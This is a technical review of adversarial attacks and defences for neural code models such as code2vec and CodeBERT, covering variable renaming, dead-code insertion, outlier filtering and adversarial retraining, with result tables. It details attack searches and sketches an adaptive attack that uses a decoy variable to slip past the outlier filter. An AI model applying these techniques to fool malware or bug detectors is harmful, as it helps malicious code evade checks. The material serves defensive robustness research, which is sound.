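# Active and passive defences for neural code models

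## How code models are attacked, and the two families of defence

A neural code model is a neural network that takes source code as input and returns, for example, a name for a function, a description of it or a verdict on whether it contains a bug. An attacker can often change that output by rewriting the program without changing what it does, sometimes by renaming a single variable. Defences fall into two families. Active defences change the model by training it further or differently. Passive defences keep the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) fixed and act when someone uses the model, for instance by cleaning the input.

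### The models and their tasks

*Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models* (Asgari, de Koning and colleagues, 2025) sorts code models into three groups. Models in the first group learn directly from code, for one task at a time. The best known is code2vec, which breaks a method into paths through its syntax tree and condenses them into one vector. The second group is pretrained models such as CodeBERT. Developers train them on a large collection of code and text, largely by hiding words for the model to fill in, and then fine-tune them on a smaller dataset for the task at hand. The third group is general-purpose language models such as GPT-4, which need no fine-tuning and take the task as a written instruction.

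Four tasks recur in work on defences:

- In method naming, the model takes the body of a method and proposes a name for it. code2vec chooses among about 200,000 names.
- In comment generation, it writes a sentence saying what a function does. Researchers usually score the sentence with BLEU, a measure of how far its wording overlaps with a comment that a person wrote.
- Defect detection asks for a yes or no: is this function vulnerable? The usual test set is Devign, a collection of about 27,000 C functions. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Security of Language Models for Code*, describe how security researchers labelled it by hand, working from commits that fixed vulnerabilities.
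- Clone detection takes two pieces of code and asks whether they do the same job. BigCloneBench, the standard Java dataset, holds six million true pairs and 260,000 false ones.

A wrong answer from a code model can be a nuisance or a security hole, depending on how the model is used. A misleading comment wastes a reader's time, but a malware author who can manipulate a malware classifier's output can get malicious code past it, and a developer inside a project can plant a bug that a bug-finding model misses.

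### One renamed variable

Yefet, Alon and Yahav (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code*, start from an ordinary bubble sort in Java. They hide the method's name, and code2vec correctly proposes `sort`, with a probability of 98.54%. In abridged form:

```java
void f(int[] array) {
    // two nested loops over the elements
    if (array[j] > array[j+1])   // swap the neighbours
}
```

Now rename the parameter:

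```java
void f(int[] ttypes) {
    // the same two loops
    if (ttypes[j] > ttypes[j+1])   // swap the neighbours
}
```

The second method sorts exactly as the first does, but code2vec predicts the name `contains` for it, with a probability of 99.97%. Renaming `array` to `mstyleids` changes the prediction to `get`, and renaming it to `possiblematches` changes it to `indexOf`. An attacker can also change the prediction without editing any existing lines. Adding one unused variable, `int upperhexdigits`, at the end of the original method makes code2vec predict `escape`, with a probability of 100%.

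Variable names matter a lot to the model, although they make no difference to the compiler. Programmers choose names to tell other people what the code is for, so names in the training data are an excellent clue to the right answer. A variable also appears in several places, so renaming it changes the input in each of them.

Yefet and colleagues used a crude test to show how direct the link between variable names and predicted labels can be. For a given label, they found the variable names that occurred most exclusively under that label in the training set, then renamed a variable to one of them. This requires only counting, with no access to the network's internals. The effect varied widely by label, changing about 91% of code2vec's correct answers to `mergeFrom` when that was the target, but under 2% to `isEmpty`.

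*Adversarial Robustness of Deep Code Comment Generation* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) draws on a more general explanation from image research, that networks learn features which predict well on ordinary data but break easily when someone interferes with them. Names in code closely fit that description.

An adversarial example, in the strict sense, is a program altered to make a model answer wrongly while the program still does the same thing. *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense Methods for Deep Learning Models* (Pan, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a review in Chinese, defines this formally. For a model f and a program x with correct answer y, a rewritten program x′ is adversarial if it is valid code, if f(x′) ≠ y, and if E(i | x′) = E(i | x) for every input i, where E(i | x) is the output of x on i.

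The formula does not show that renaming identifiers can change the correct output. Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with a one-line function named `avg_velocity` that divides `distance` by `time`. Renaming `distance` to `mass`, `time` to `volume` and the function to `density` leaves the arithmetic the same, but a good comment for the function would now be different, so a model that changes its answer is not making a mistake. Zhou and colleagues therefore allow only replacement names close in meaning to the original. Defect detection and clone detection mostly avoid this problem because the right answer depends on what the code does, not on its names.

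Renaming is the most common attack, but Pan and colleagues list sixteen kinds of semantics-preserving change, meaning edits that leave a program's behaviour unchanged. An attacker can also insert dead code, which never runs or has no effect, or restructure the program by turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop, rewriting `a > b` as `b < a`, or swapping the two branches of an `if`. Removing dead code before the model receives the program is an incomplete defence, because no procedure can find all unreachable code in general. Poisoning and backdoor attacks, which plant a weakness in the training data or the model itself, are a separate problem with their own defences.

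### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute its gradients (*Adversarial Attacks on Code Models with Discriminative Graph Patterns*, 2023). A white-box attack such as DAMP, the renaming attack of Yefet and colleagues, uses gradients to find a variable name that pushes the model towards a wrong answer. The model's weights stay fixed, whereas ordinary training keeps the program fixed and uses gradients to adjust the weights and reduce the error.

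A black-box attacker can only send programs to the model and look at its output. ACCENT, an attack by Zhou and colleagues, works this way. For each longer identifier (a name chosen by the programmer for a variable, function or parameter), it tries the five names closest in meaning and keeps the one that damages the generated comment most. Pan and colleagues consider the black-box setting more realistic, because owners usually run their models on remote servers. According to Chen and colleagues, black-box attacks generally take longer and succeed less often than white-box ones.

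A transferred attack falls between the two. The attacker computes adversarial examples on another model, perhaps an imitation trained on the target's outputs, and tries them on the target. The evidence is mixed. Yefet and colleagues found no significant sign that their examples transferred between models trained on the same data, for example from one graph network to another. Zhou and colleagues report that ACCENT's examples transfer between comment generators better than those of the rival attacks they tried. *Transfer Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models on Coding Tasks* (2023) shows that examples computed on small, older networks also fool large language models, with much less effort than attacking the large model directly. Keeping a model's weights secret is therefore not reliable protection.

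Attackers also have different goals. A non-targeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, whereas a targeted attack must make it give a particular one, such as `contains` for the bubble sort.

The most important question in judging a defence is whether the attack was run against the defended model. Suppose a filter g replaces suspicious names in a program before the model f sees it. An ordinary attacker searches for a program x′ that makes f(x′) wrong, then submits it to the defended system, which computes f(g(x′)). An adaptive attack is run with the defence in place, so the attacker searches for an x′ that makes f(g(x′)) wrong. If the defence is retraining, an adaptive attacker computes new examples against the new weights instead of reusing those that fooled the old ones. A black-box attacker who queries a defended service is adaptive in this sense even without knowing that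 a defence exists. An attacker who knows how the defence works can design the search around it, which is a harder test.

Papers do not always run that test, and readers cannot tell from the label "white-box" whether they did. Chen and colleagues define a white-box attacker as one who also knows the defence. Yefet and colleagues give their attacker the model f but not the filter g, so their results for filters hold only against an attacker who is unaware of the filter.

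An unseen attack uses an attack method, or a kind of program change, that the defender did not use in building the defence. For example, inserting dead code is an unseen attack on a model retrained on renamed variables. The attack is also adaptive if the attacker chose that dead code by testing it on the retrained model. A defence can withstand unseen attacks but fail against adaptive ones, or the reverse.

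### Two numbers to read together

Attack success rate is the share of adversarial examples that make the model answer wrongly. Researchers normally count only programs that the model got right beforehand, since there is no point in attacking a wrong answer. If a model is right on 800 of 1,000 functions and an attacker turns 600 of those answers wrong, the attack success rate is 600 out of 800, or 75%, while accuracy on all 1,000 functions falls from 80% to 20%. Papers that report attack success rate are therefore not directly comparable with papers that report accuracy under attack.

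Some papers instead report robustness, the share of answers that stay unchanged under attack, so a higher number is better for the defender. Yefet and colleagues report 6% robustness for code2vec against non-targeted renaming, meaning the attack succeeded 94% of the time. Code2vec's robustness against the target `run` is 51.52%, but the two figures aren't directly comparable, because a model counts as robust to a targeted attack whenever it avoids the attacker's chosen label, even if its answer is wrong.

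Asgari and colleagues describe an even looser version, in which testers measure how often a model's output changes after edits that preserve the code's behaviour. Testers don't need to know the correct answer, but a model can score well by being consistently wrong. After reviewing 45 papers, Asgari and colleagues ask researchers to standardise the names of their metrics and cite exact formulas, which suggests that current usage is inconsistent. Comment generation usually has no single right answer, so an attack succeeds if it lowers a score such as BLEU.

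The second number, clean accuracy, is accuracy on unattacked inputs. It shows whether a defence hurts the model's ordinary performance. Replacing every variable name with the same placeholder, for example, would make renaming attacks useless but would also remove all the information in the names. The choice of test programs matters here too. Yefet and colleagues measure their defences on programs that the undefended code2vec already gets right, so the original model scores 100 by construction. A defended model can only match or fall below that score, and any program it newly gets right isn't counted.

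### Active and passive defences

A defence is active if it changes the model's weights and passive otherwise. Active defences include adversarial training, which trains a model from the start on both original and adversarial examples, and adversarial fine-tuning, which further trains an already trained model on adversarial examples. Passive defences include input denoising, which replaces misleading identifiers before the system accepts the model's answer, randomised smoothing, which judges a program by the model's answers on many randomly altered copies of it, and prompt instructions that warn a language model about tampered code.

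Masked training is an active defence because it changes the model's weights and requires the developer to do the training, even though it uses no adversarial examples. The developer hides some identifiers in copies of the training programs and trains on the copies together with the originals. Zhou and colleagues use the method and describe it as a lightweight form of adversarial training.

Other authors divide defences differently. Yefet and colleagues separate defences that need retraining from those that do not, which is close to the split between active and passive. Zhou and colleagues divide them into detection, where the defender tries to identify adversarial examples and keep them away from the model, and model enhancement, where the defender trains a more robust model. Randomised smoothing does not obviously fit either of these two categories, since it can work without flagging any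 input as adversarial.

The scheme in Chen and colleagues' review is harder to map onto the division between active and passive defences. Of the 68 papers they collected, nine propose defences against adversarial examples, and they sort these into input modification, model modification and additional models. Despite its passive-sounding name, input modification mostly means adversarial training, because the modified inputs are training data. The only entry under model modification is SVEN, a method for steering code generators towards secure code. It is also hard to classify as active or passive, because it trains a set of extra vectors but leaves the model's weights unchanged.

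The Chinese survey by Pan and colleagues groups defences by the stage at which they act and does not call them "active" or "passive". In this grouping, adversarial training acts during training, backdoor defence across the whole training cycle, defensive distillation (training a simpler model on the outputs of a larger one) during model optimisation, and data detection when the model is in use. The survey places the prompt-based defence under adversarial training, although it notes that this defence requires no retraining.

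The table shows where four defences land. A dash means that the authors do not place the method.

| Defence | Family | Yefet and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | Pan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Active | With retraining | Input modification | Adversarial training |
| SPACE, which trains on small shifts in the numerical form of identifiers | Active | – | Additional models | Adversarial training |
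| Replacing a variable name that fits badly with the rest | Passive | Without retraining | – | Data detection |
| Prompt instructions to a language model | Passive | – | Additional models | Adversarial training |

Both reviews put SPACE and the prompt instructions in the same class, but a company that rents a language model through an API can write a prompt right away and may have no way to run SPACE. For someone choosing a defence, that difference matters more than the ones the reviews track, so this report sorts defences by whether they change the model's weights.

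Three questions apply to every defence in either family. The first is how much work it requires and when. An active defence does most of its work before deployment and needs access to the weights, while a passive one usually adds work to each query for as long as the model is in service. The second is how the defence affects accuracy on clean inputs, since most programs a model receives come from people who are not trying to fool it. The third is which attacks it was tested against, and whether any of them was unseen or adaptive. The prompt defences in *Transfer Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models on Coding Tasks*, for example, aim to counter code changes that the defender already knows about.

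## Defences with and without retraining compared on code2vec

Yefet and colleagues tested defences with and without retraining on code2vec, against an attack called DAMP. The network's developers had already trained it on Java-large, a collection of more than 16 million Java methods from popular GitHub projects. When DAMP renamed a single variable to provoke any wrong answer, the undefended network kept its right answer on only 6% of programs. A passive filter that hides one suspicious name raised that to 74.35%, and adversarial training raised it to 68.80%. The filter scored higher without retraining the network, but the attacker probably knew more in one test than in the other, and both tests cover only attacks that work through variable names.

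### How DAMP finds a name

An ordinary training step moves the weights θ a little way against the gradient of the loss J, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse:

θ_new = θ − η · ∇_θ J(θ, c, y)

Here c is the program, y is the correct answer and η is the step size. DAMP (Discrete Adversarial Manipulation of Programs) keeps θ fixed and takes the gradient with respect to a variable name.

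code2vec stores its vocabulary as a table with one row of numbers for each name, and a name enters the network as a row number. The order of the rows is arbitrary, and the derivative of the loss with respect to the row number is zero almost everywhere, so it can't guide the attacker's choice of a new name. DAMP therefore writes the name as a one-hot vector, which has one slot for every name in the vocabulary, with a 1 in the slot of the current name and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying the table by this vector picks out the same row as before, but the loss now has a gradient for every slot.

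For a targeted attack with the label y_bad, the step is

v′ = v̄ − η · ∇_v̄ J(θ, c, y_bad)

where v̄ is the one-hot vector of the current name. The formula treats y_bad as if it were the right answer and moves towards a lower loss. A non-targeted attack uses the true label and moves the other way, towards a higher loss:

v′ = v̄ + η · ∇_v̄ J(θ, c, y)

The result v′ has one score for each name in the vocabulary, and DAMP picks the name with the largest score. Suppose the vocabulary contains only `array`, `items`, `ttypes` and `count`, and the variable is named `array`, so v̄ = (1, 0, 0, 0). If the gradient for the target `contains` is (0.2, −0.1, −3.0, 0.4) and η is 1, then v′ is (0.8, 0.1, 3.0, −0.4). The largest score is for `ttypes`, so DAMP renames `array` to `ttypes` everywhere in the method.

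The gradient only estimates the effect of a small change, and replacing a name is a large one, so DAMP runs the model on the renamed program to check whether the answer has changed. If it has not, the search continues, limited by its width (the number of top-scoring names to try at each step) and its depth (the number of steps). For code2vec, Yefet and colleagues set both to two, which allows at most six new names, two from the first step and two more from each of those. The search takes a few seconds at most, changes only one variable, and skips names that the method already uses.

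DAMP uses the same procedure to attack with dead code. It adds an unused variable declaration with a random name at the end of the method, without changing any existing line, then searches for a more effective name. code2vec keeps 21.83% of its right answers under this attack, compared with 6% under renaming. Yefet and colleagues suspect that the added name has less influence because it affects only a small part of the code.

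To test how much of the damage comes from the gradient, Yefet and colleagues replaced a variable's name with random names from the vocabulary, allowing as many tries as DAMP had. This changed about 66% of code2vec's correct predictions, compared with 94% for DAMP, so an attacker without gradients could still do a lot of harm. In a few cases, one piece of dead code worked across programs: adding `int introsorter = 0;` to several unrelated methods made code2vec name each of them `sort` with a probability of 100%.

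### The defences

The simplest passive defence is a filter that replaces every variable name in an incoming program with an "unknown" placeholder. It blocks every renaming attack but discards all the information in the names.

Outlier detection hides at most one name. Its premise is that an adversarial name will have little to do with the rest of the method: among `swapped`, `temp` and `length`, a name like `ttypes` should stick out. For each variable z in the program c, the filter measures how far the vector of z lies from the average vector of the other names and literal values, and it picks the variable z* that lies farthest away:

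z* = argmax over z in Var(c) of ‖ (Σ vec(v)) / |Sym(c)| − vec(z) ‖₂

Var(c) is the set of variables, Sym(c) is the set of all identifiers and literals, and the sum runs over every v in Sym(c) except z. The printed formula still counts z in the divisor, so the average is slightly too small. If the distance for z* is greater than a threshold σ, which Yefet and colleagues set to 2.7, the filter replaces only that name with the placeholder. Otherwise it leaves the program unchanged.

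In a made-up example, three symbols have the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and the suspicious variable has (4, 4). The first three vectors sum to (2, 2), and dividing by four gives (0.5, 0.5). The suspicious variable is about 4.95 away from that point, so the filter hides its name. A variable at (2, 2) would be only about 2.1 away and would stay. In code2vec the vectors have 128 numbers, according to the settings in the code that Yefet and colleagues published.

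The active defences all change the training:

- Training without names uses the same placeholder for every variable, but during training as well as in use. The model can then learn to rely on other signals, such as the structure of the code.
- Adversarial training adds a second loss. For each training program x, one step of the non-targeted attack produces an altered program x′, and the training minimises J(θ, x, y) + J_adv(θ, x′, y), the loss on the original plus the loss on the altered copy.
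- Adversarial fine-tuning first trains the model normally for several passes over the data. It then makes one more pass using only the altered programs.
- A smaller vocabulary keeps the 10,000, 50,000 or 100,000 most frequent names and replaces the rest with the placeholder. The idea is that a network sees common names often enough during training to learn stable vectors for them.

Adversarial training makes training about three times slower, which fits the number of gradients it needs. Each step computes the ordinary gradient, a second to choose the new name, and a third to learn from the altered program. Networks of this kind were already slow to train. *Demystifying What Code Summarization Models Learned* (Wang and Wang, 2023) reports that code2seq, a close relative of code2vec, takes more than a week to train on Java-large. Outlier detection needs no training and adds only a few averages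 and subtractions to each query.

### Results

Yefet and colleagues report accuracy on clean inputs as precision, recall and F1. In method naming, these measures usually give partial credit for a name that is partly right. *On the Generalizability of Neural Program Models with respect to Semantic-Preserving Program Transformations* (Rabin, Bui and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a method called `computeResult`. A model that proposes `compute` has a precision of 100%, because the one word it proposed is correct, and a recall of 50%, because it found one of the two words in the name. F1, the harmonic mean of the two, is about 67%.

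The table gives robustness in per cent, then the three measures of accuracy on clean inputs. "Any" means a non-targeted attack, and "`run`" means an attack that tries to make the model predict `run`.

| Defence | Family | Renaming, any | Renaming, `run` | Dead code, any | Dead code, `run` | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 6.0 | 51.52 | 22.83 | 77.63 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
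| Hiding all names in use | Passive | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 78.78 | 80.83 | 79.98 |
| Outlier detection | Passive | 74.35 | 96.49 | 96.73 | 95.76 | 98.18 | 97.75 | 97.92 |
| Training without names | Active | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 89.74 | 90.86 | 90.40 |
| Adversarial training | Active | 68.80 | 94.48 | 99.33 | 99.98 | 98.09 | 92.96 | 94.98 |
| Adversarial fine-tuning | Active | 13.59 | 68.94 | 31.07 | 56.64 | 85.51 | 84.86 | 85.12 |
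| Vocabulary of 10,000 | Active | 6.56 | 45.78 | 31.13 | 94.55 | 90.50 | 94.26 | 92.66 |
| Vocabulary of 50,000 | Active | 3.18 | 40.48 | 20.01 | 94.04 | 94.51 | 100 | 98.00 |
| Vocabulary of 100,000 | Active | 2.61 | 32.48 | 19.64 | 68.58 | 96.84 | 99.97 | 98.99 |

A few figures differ between Yefet and colleagues' table and their prose. For outlier detection, the prose gives an F1 of 97.02 and a lowest robustness of 75.35%, while the table gives 97.92 and 74.35%. The table's F1 is probably right, because the prose figure is lower than both precision and recall, which is impossible for their harmonic mean. The undefended model's robustness to dead code is 22.83% in the defence results but 21.83% in the attack results. None of these differences changes the ranking of the defences.

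Outlier detection and adversarial training work much better than the other defences, because both keep most of the model's accuracy and stop most of the attacks. With either defence, though, renaming one variable still changes between a quarter and a third of the answers that the undefended model got right.

Adversarial fine-tuning did surprisingly badly. It lowered F1 by about 15 points and raised robustness to renaming only from 6% to 13.59%. Robustness to dead code aimed at `run` fell from 77.63% to 56.64%. Yefet and colleagues do not explain the result. One plausible reason is that the last pass contains no original programs, so nothing in it reinforces what the model had already learned. The network was trained from scratch on a single task, so the result may not hold for pretrained models such as CodeBERT, which developers fine-tune anyway.

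Smaller vocabularies hardly helped, evidently because common names are enough to mislead the model. With 50,000 or 100,000 names, it was slightly easier to fool by renaming than the original.

Hiding all names gives full robustness whether or not the developer retrains, but retraining recovers about half of the lost accuracy, with an F1 of 90.40 instead of 79.98. Compton, Frank and colleagues (2020) found a similar loss on Java-large in *Embedding Java Classes with code2vec*. They trained code2vec on programs with each variable name replaced by a random string of letters. Their tool failed on some files, so they also trained an ordinary model on an equally small dataset for comparison. On the full test set, F1 fell from 0.431 to 0.386, about 10%. Part of that loss is unavoidable because the name of a simple method like `getName` depends on the name of the variable it returns.

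Results on method naming may overstate how much a model loses on other tasks when it is trained without names. Compton and colleagues also fed code2vec's vectors to other classifiers and scored them with kappa, which measures how much better a classifier does than guessing. Without names, kappa rose from 0.699 to 0.758 for sorting algorithms into categories and from 0.265 to 0.285 for bug detection, still a poor result. It stayed level for malware types. For identifying a program's author it fell from 0.261 to 0.200, which is unsurprising because people have naming habits. Developers whose task depends on what the code does, rather than on what its author called things, might therefore lose little or nothing by training without names.

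### The threshold as a dial

The threshold σ in outlier detection lets a defender choose how much accuracy to give up for robustness. With a very high threshold, no name counts as an outlier, and the system behaves exactly like the undefended model. With a threshold near zero, the filter hides the most distant variable in almost every program, whether or not the program was attacked. Yefet and colleagues found that the system is then almost as robust to renaming as one that hides every name, but its F1 drops. Hiding one name is enough because the attack renames only one.

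Yefet and colleagues chose a threshold of 2.7 on a separate validation set, where it gave about 75% robustness to non-targeted renaming and reduced F1 by about 2%. The threshold is a command-line option in their released code, so a defender can tighten it during an attack and loosen it afterwards. With adversarial training, the balance between robustness and F1 is fixed when training ends, and changing it requires another slow training run.

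Yefet and colleagues tuned the filter's threshold on renaming, so dead code is a small test of how it handles an unseen attack. The filter still reached 96.73% against non-targeted dead code, and adversarial training reached 99.33%. The altered programs used in adversarial training are described only in terms of renaming. If they contained no dead code, adversarial training also withstood a kind of attack it had not been trained on. This would be a modest success, though, because both attacks plant a misleading name from the same vocabulary and choose it with the same gradient.

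Against renaming, the better defence depended on the target label. Of the ten targets Yefet and colleagues tried, outlier detection was more robust for six and adversarial training for four. For `load`, outlier detection raised robustness only from 55.65% to 60.27%, while adversarial training reached 88.29%. For `clear`, outlier detection reached 98.77% and adversarial training 85.09%. Against dead code, adversarial training was more robust for every target and never fell below 99.97%, while outlier detection did slightly worse than no defence for `load`. Presumably some misleading names are close enough to ordinary ones to pass the distance test. Combining the defences seems an obvious next step, but Yefet and colleagues do not report testing them together.

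### What the attacker knew

The attacker in these tests does not know about the filter, so DAMP looks for a name that fools code2vec alone, which outlier detection may then remove. A retrained model has no separate defence to keep secret, and DAMP attacks it directly, using gradients computed on the new weights. Yefet and colleagues do not state this explicitly, but their results for small vocabularies support it. Those models were easier to fool than the original, which would be odd if the attack had only reused names chosen for the original.

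Adversarial training scored 68.80% against an attacker who knows the defended model, while outlier detection scored 74.35% against one who does not know about the defence. This difference in attackers favours outlier detection, so its lead of about six points is no reason to prefer it where attackers can study or query the whole system.

An adaptive version of DAMP would not be hard to write. After choosing a candidate name, DAMP already runs the model to see whether the answer has changed. An attacker who can query the defended system could run the same check with the filter in place and keep only names that still change the answer. The published code lets the attacker choose from 100,000 names, which gives many candidates to search for one within 2.7 of the average. The attacker could also exploit the fact that the filter hides at most one name, by renaming one variable to mislead the model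 and adding an unused variable with an even stranger name as a decoy. If the decoy lies farthest from the average, the filter hides it and lets the misleading name through. Yefet and colleagues tried neither attack, so we don't know how far the filter's robustness would fall.

Replacing every variable name protects against renaming attacks even if the attacker knows about the filter, because the model's answer is the same for every possible renaming. The argument is weaker for dead code, because an unused declaration still adds branches to the syntax tree after its name is hidden, although Yefet and colleagues report 100% there too.

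For the target `run`, simply counting which names go with which label produced a stronger attack on the undefended model than DAMP did. Robustness to renaming was 40.92% under the counting attack and 51.52% under DAMP. Yefet and colleagues tested the defences only against DAMP, so the `run` columns may overstate the robustness of all of them.

### Changes that leave the names alone

Yefet and colleagues chose renaming and unused declarations because a program can apply both safely without analysing what the code does. They left out changes such as reordering statements, which need that analysis and give no gradient to steer a targeted attack. This limit is reasonable for studying DAMP but serious for evaluating defences, because code2vec is also sensitive to changes that involve no variable names.

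Rabin and colleagues applied six semantics-preserving changes to the Java-large test methods, one place at a time and without searching for the most harmful version. Renaming a variable to something like `var0` changed 42% of code2vec's predictions. Swapping two independent statements changed 64%, converting between `for` and `while` loops changed 47%, and adding an unused declaration changed 31%. These percentages include methods that code2vec had already misnamed, and its wrong predictions change more often than its correct ones. Across the six changes and three datasets, 10% to 43% of the correct predictions changed. Only about 22,000 of the 371,000 test methods contained two statements that could be swapped, while about 253,000 had a variable to rename.

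A deliberate search for adversarial examples does more damage. Wang and Wang found that swapping the operands of a multiplication misleads code2vec about a factorial function. Its top prediction is correct with `return n * f(n-1)`, but none of its top five predictions is close with `return f(n-1) * n`. They then searched for adversarial examples without any renaming, using only swapped operands, reordered statements and equivalent library calls, and found one for 69% of the programs on Java-large.

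They attribute this to code2vec basing its prediction on a small part of the method. They deleted statements for as long as the prediction stayed the same, and on Java-large the remaining fragment averaged about 14 tokens, or 21% of the method. An edit inside that fragment can change the prediction even if it changes no names. None of these experiments included a defended model, so they do not show how well outlier detection or adversarial training would work against such edits. However, outlier detection checks only names, so a swapped multiplication should not trigger it. Training without names removes one source of misleading clues but makes the model depend even more on the structure that these other edits change.

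### What the scores leave out

The undefended model has an F1 of 100 because the test set contains only programs it had named correctly. Yefet and colleagues also excluded methods with no variables or parameters. Rabin and colleagues measured an F1 of about 38 for their own code2vec model on the whole Java-large test set. The drop from 100 to 97.92 therefore shows the effect of outlier detection only on the easier programs.

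This choice may be unfair to retraining in particular, because it gives no credit for new correct answers. Some of the apparent five-point loss from adversarial training could be an effect of this selection. A test on all the methods would settle this, and would give a more useful number to a developer deciding whether to accept a threefold increase in training time.

The percentages were also measured on a network from 2019. code2vec had about 350 million parameters, and with the settings in the published code almost half of them would go into the table of name vectors, which has room for 1.3 million names. A table that large contains many names that appeared only a few times in training, and DAMP could pick from them. Yefet and colleagues also attacked two graph networks, GGNN and GNN-FiLM, which choose the right variable for a gap in a C# program. Without any defence, these kept 57.99%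 and 83.55% of their right answers under non-targeted renaming, compared with 6% for code2vec. Part of the difference comes from the task, since the graph networks choose among two to five variables and code2vec among about 200,000 names. Yefet and colleagues did not test the defences on these more robust networks, so their value there is unknown.

The details of outlier detection do not carry over directly to later models. The threshold of 2.7 applies only to code2vec's vector space, so a defender using another network would have to tune a new one. CodeBERT and later language models also split names into pieces, so a defender would first have to decide how to define a vector for a whole name.

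## Retraining on adversarial examples, tested against other attacks

Adversarial fine-tuning did badly on code2vec, where Yefet and colleagues ended training with a pass over only the altered programs. Researchers have since made it the usual active defence for pretrained models such as CodeBERT, but they keep the original programs in the training set. The retrained models give correct outputs for many of the examples that fooled the old model. The protection is much less dependable when an attacker searches for new examples against the retrained model, or edits programs in ways the training set did not cover.

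### How the retraining works

*XOXO* (2025), a study of renaming attacks on AI coding assistants, follows the usual recipe:

1. Fine-tune the model on the task as normal.
2. Attack it on the programs in the training set. Keep one altered copy of each program, either one that fools the model or, if the attack fails, the one that most lowers its confidence in the right answer.
3. Give each altered copy the label of the original program and shuffle the copies into the original training data.
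4. Fine-tune the model on the combined set.

The old label is still right as long as the edits leave the program's behaviour alone.

Running the attack takes most of the compute in adversarial retraining. ALERT, a renaming attack, needs about 1,080 queries per program to attack CodeBERT on defect detection. At that rate, attacking all 21,854 training functions in Devign would take about 24 million queries. SPACE and RoPGen avoid this by retraining without an attack on each program.

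### Where the altered programs come from

MHM, ALERT and RNNS only rename identifiers, but they search for names differently. MHM draws 1,500 candidate words at random from a fixed dictionary and uses Metropolis-Hastings sampling, which sometimes keeps an unhelpful change so that the search doesn't get stuck. The resulting names can be long and meaningless. ALERT uses a pretrained model to generate 60 natural-looking replacements for each variable, then combines a greedy search with a genetic algorithm to find names that fool the target.

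RNNS, which Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *A Black-Box Attack on Code Models via Representation Nearest Neighbor Search*, introduced, picks from a large collection of real variable names. It turns each name into a vector and predicts where in that space a more damaging name is likely to be:

Δe = E(current) − E(previous)

Δs ← (1 − α) · Δs + α · Δe

seed = E(current) + Δs

E(current) is the vector of the best name so far, E(previous) is the vector of the best name before it, and α is 0.2. The seed therefore lies a little further in the direction that has been working. RNNS tries the 60 names nearest to the seed on the model, leaving out any that differ too much from the original in meaning or length. In one Java program it succeeded by renaming `b` to `h`, whereas ALERT renamed two variables and MHM renamed almost all of them.

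CARROT can rename identifiers or insert dead code, guided either by gradients or by random choice.

CODA, from Tian, Chen and Jin's *Code Difference Guided Adversarial Example Generation for Deep Code Models* (2023), also changes the structure of the program. It looks for training programs that are similar to the target program and are labelled with the model's second most likely answer, then makes the target look more like them. In the paper's example, CodeBERT correctly recognises a bubble sort that uses `for` loops and the names `a` and `n`. A palindrome checker in the training set uses `while` loops and the names `t` and `len`. After CODA rewrites the sort with `while` loops and those names, CodeBERT classifies it as a palindrome checker with 90.88% confidence.

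GraphCodeAttack, the attack in *Adversarial Attacks on Code Models with Discriminative Graph Patterns*, only inserts dead code. It looks for fragments of syntax tree that are common in programs with one predicted answer and rare in those with another. For a pattern P, the score is

q(P) = −(a₀ · a₁ + b₀ · b₁)

where b₀ and b₁ count the programs in each class that contain P, and a₀ and a₁ count those that do not. With ten programs per class, a pattern found in all of one class and none of the other scores 0, the best possible. A pattern found in half of each class scores −50. A second language model turns the abstract pattern into concrete code, and GraphCodeAttack inserts it next to the statement that matters most to the target's answer. To keep the code from running, it adds `false &&` to the front of any condition or puts the fragment in a dead block.

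For retraining, GraphCodeAttack inserts patterns at random into half of the training samples on average, up to five times each. Because this requires no search, it takes much less computation to produce training data than ALERT or CARROT.

### What counts as another attack

A retrained model can generalise in three ways. It may resist the same attack on new programs, which shows only that it has not memorised its training examples. It may resist another search method that makes the same kind of change, as when developers train on ALERT's renamings and test on MHM's. Or it may resist a different kind of change, such as inserting dead code, after training on renaming.

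The last column of the table shows whether the researchers tested the retrained model on examples computed against the original model or reran the attack on the retrained model, as an adaptive attacker would.

| Study | Same attack, new programs | Another search, same change | Another kind of change | Test examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphCodeAttack | Yes | Yes, ALERT and CARROT | Yes, renaming and dead code | Replayed |
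| Tian and colleagues | Yes | Partly | Partly, since CODA mixes renaming and restructuring | Replayed |
| Zhang and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | Rerun |
| Risse and Böhme | Yes | No | Yes, ten kinds of edit and a random mix | Fixed edits, no search |

In a study of vulnerability detectors from the same year as the other three, Risse and Böhme point out that earlier researchers had tested retrained models on edits similar to those used in training. ALERT's developers, for instance, trained on their own renamings, tested against another renaming method, and found an improvement.

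### Old examples on new weights

GraphCodeAttack retrained CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, a related model that also uses the flow of data between variables. The tasks were defect detection on Devign, clone detection, and authorship attribution (identifying which of 66 programmers wrote a Python file). The paper used only the random renaming part of CARROT.

The table gives the percentage of old adversarial examples that each retrained model answered correctly. "ALERT → CARROT" means training on ALERT's examples and testing on CARROT's, and GCA stands for GraphCodeAttack.

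| Task and model | CARROT → CARROT | ALERT → CARROT | GCA → CARROT | CARROT → ALERT | ALERT → ALERT | GCA → ALERT | CARROT → GCA | ALERT → GCA | GCA → GCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorship, CodeBERT | 25.28 | 67.81 | 37.93 | 80.95 | 87.36 | 80.95 | 29.16 | 60.67 | 76.61 |
| Authorship, GraphCodeBERT | 0.00 | 2.53 | 2.53 | 51.43 | 96.21 | 91.43 | 0.96 | 2.70 | 41.44 |
| Defects, CodeBERT | 51.45 | 53.64 | 49.50 | 85.18 | 88.11 | 73.62 | 59.57 | 57.86 | 60.47 |
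| Defects, GraphCodeBERT | 56.35 | 52.42 | 52.57 | 79.66 | 89.04 | 78.93 | 57.80 | 58.20 | 59.95 |
| Clones, CodeBERT | 95.68 | 96.06 | 97.22 | 90.12 | 91.90 | 91.20 | 92.32 | 93.41 | 96.74 |
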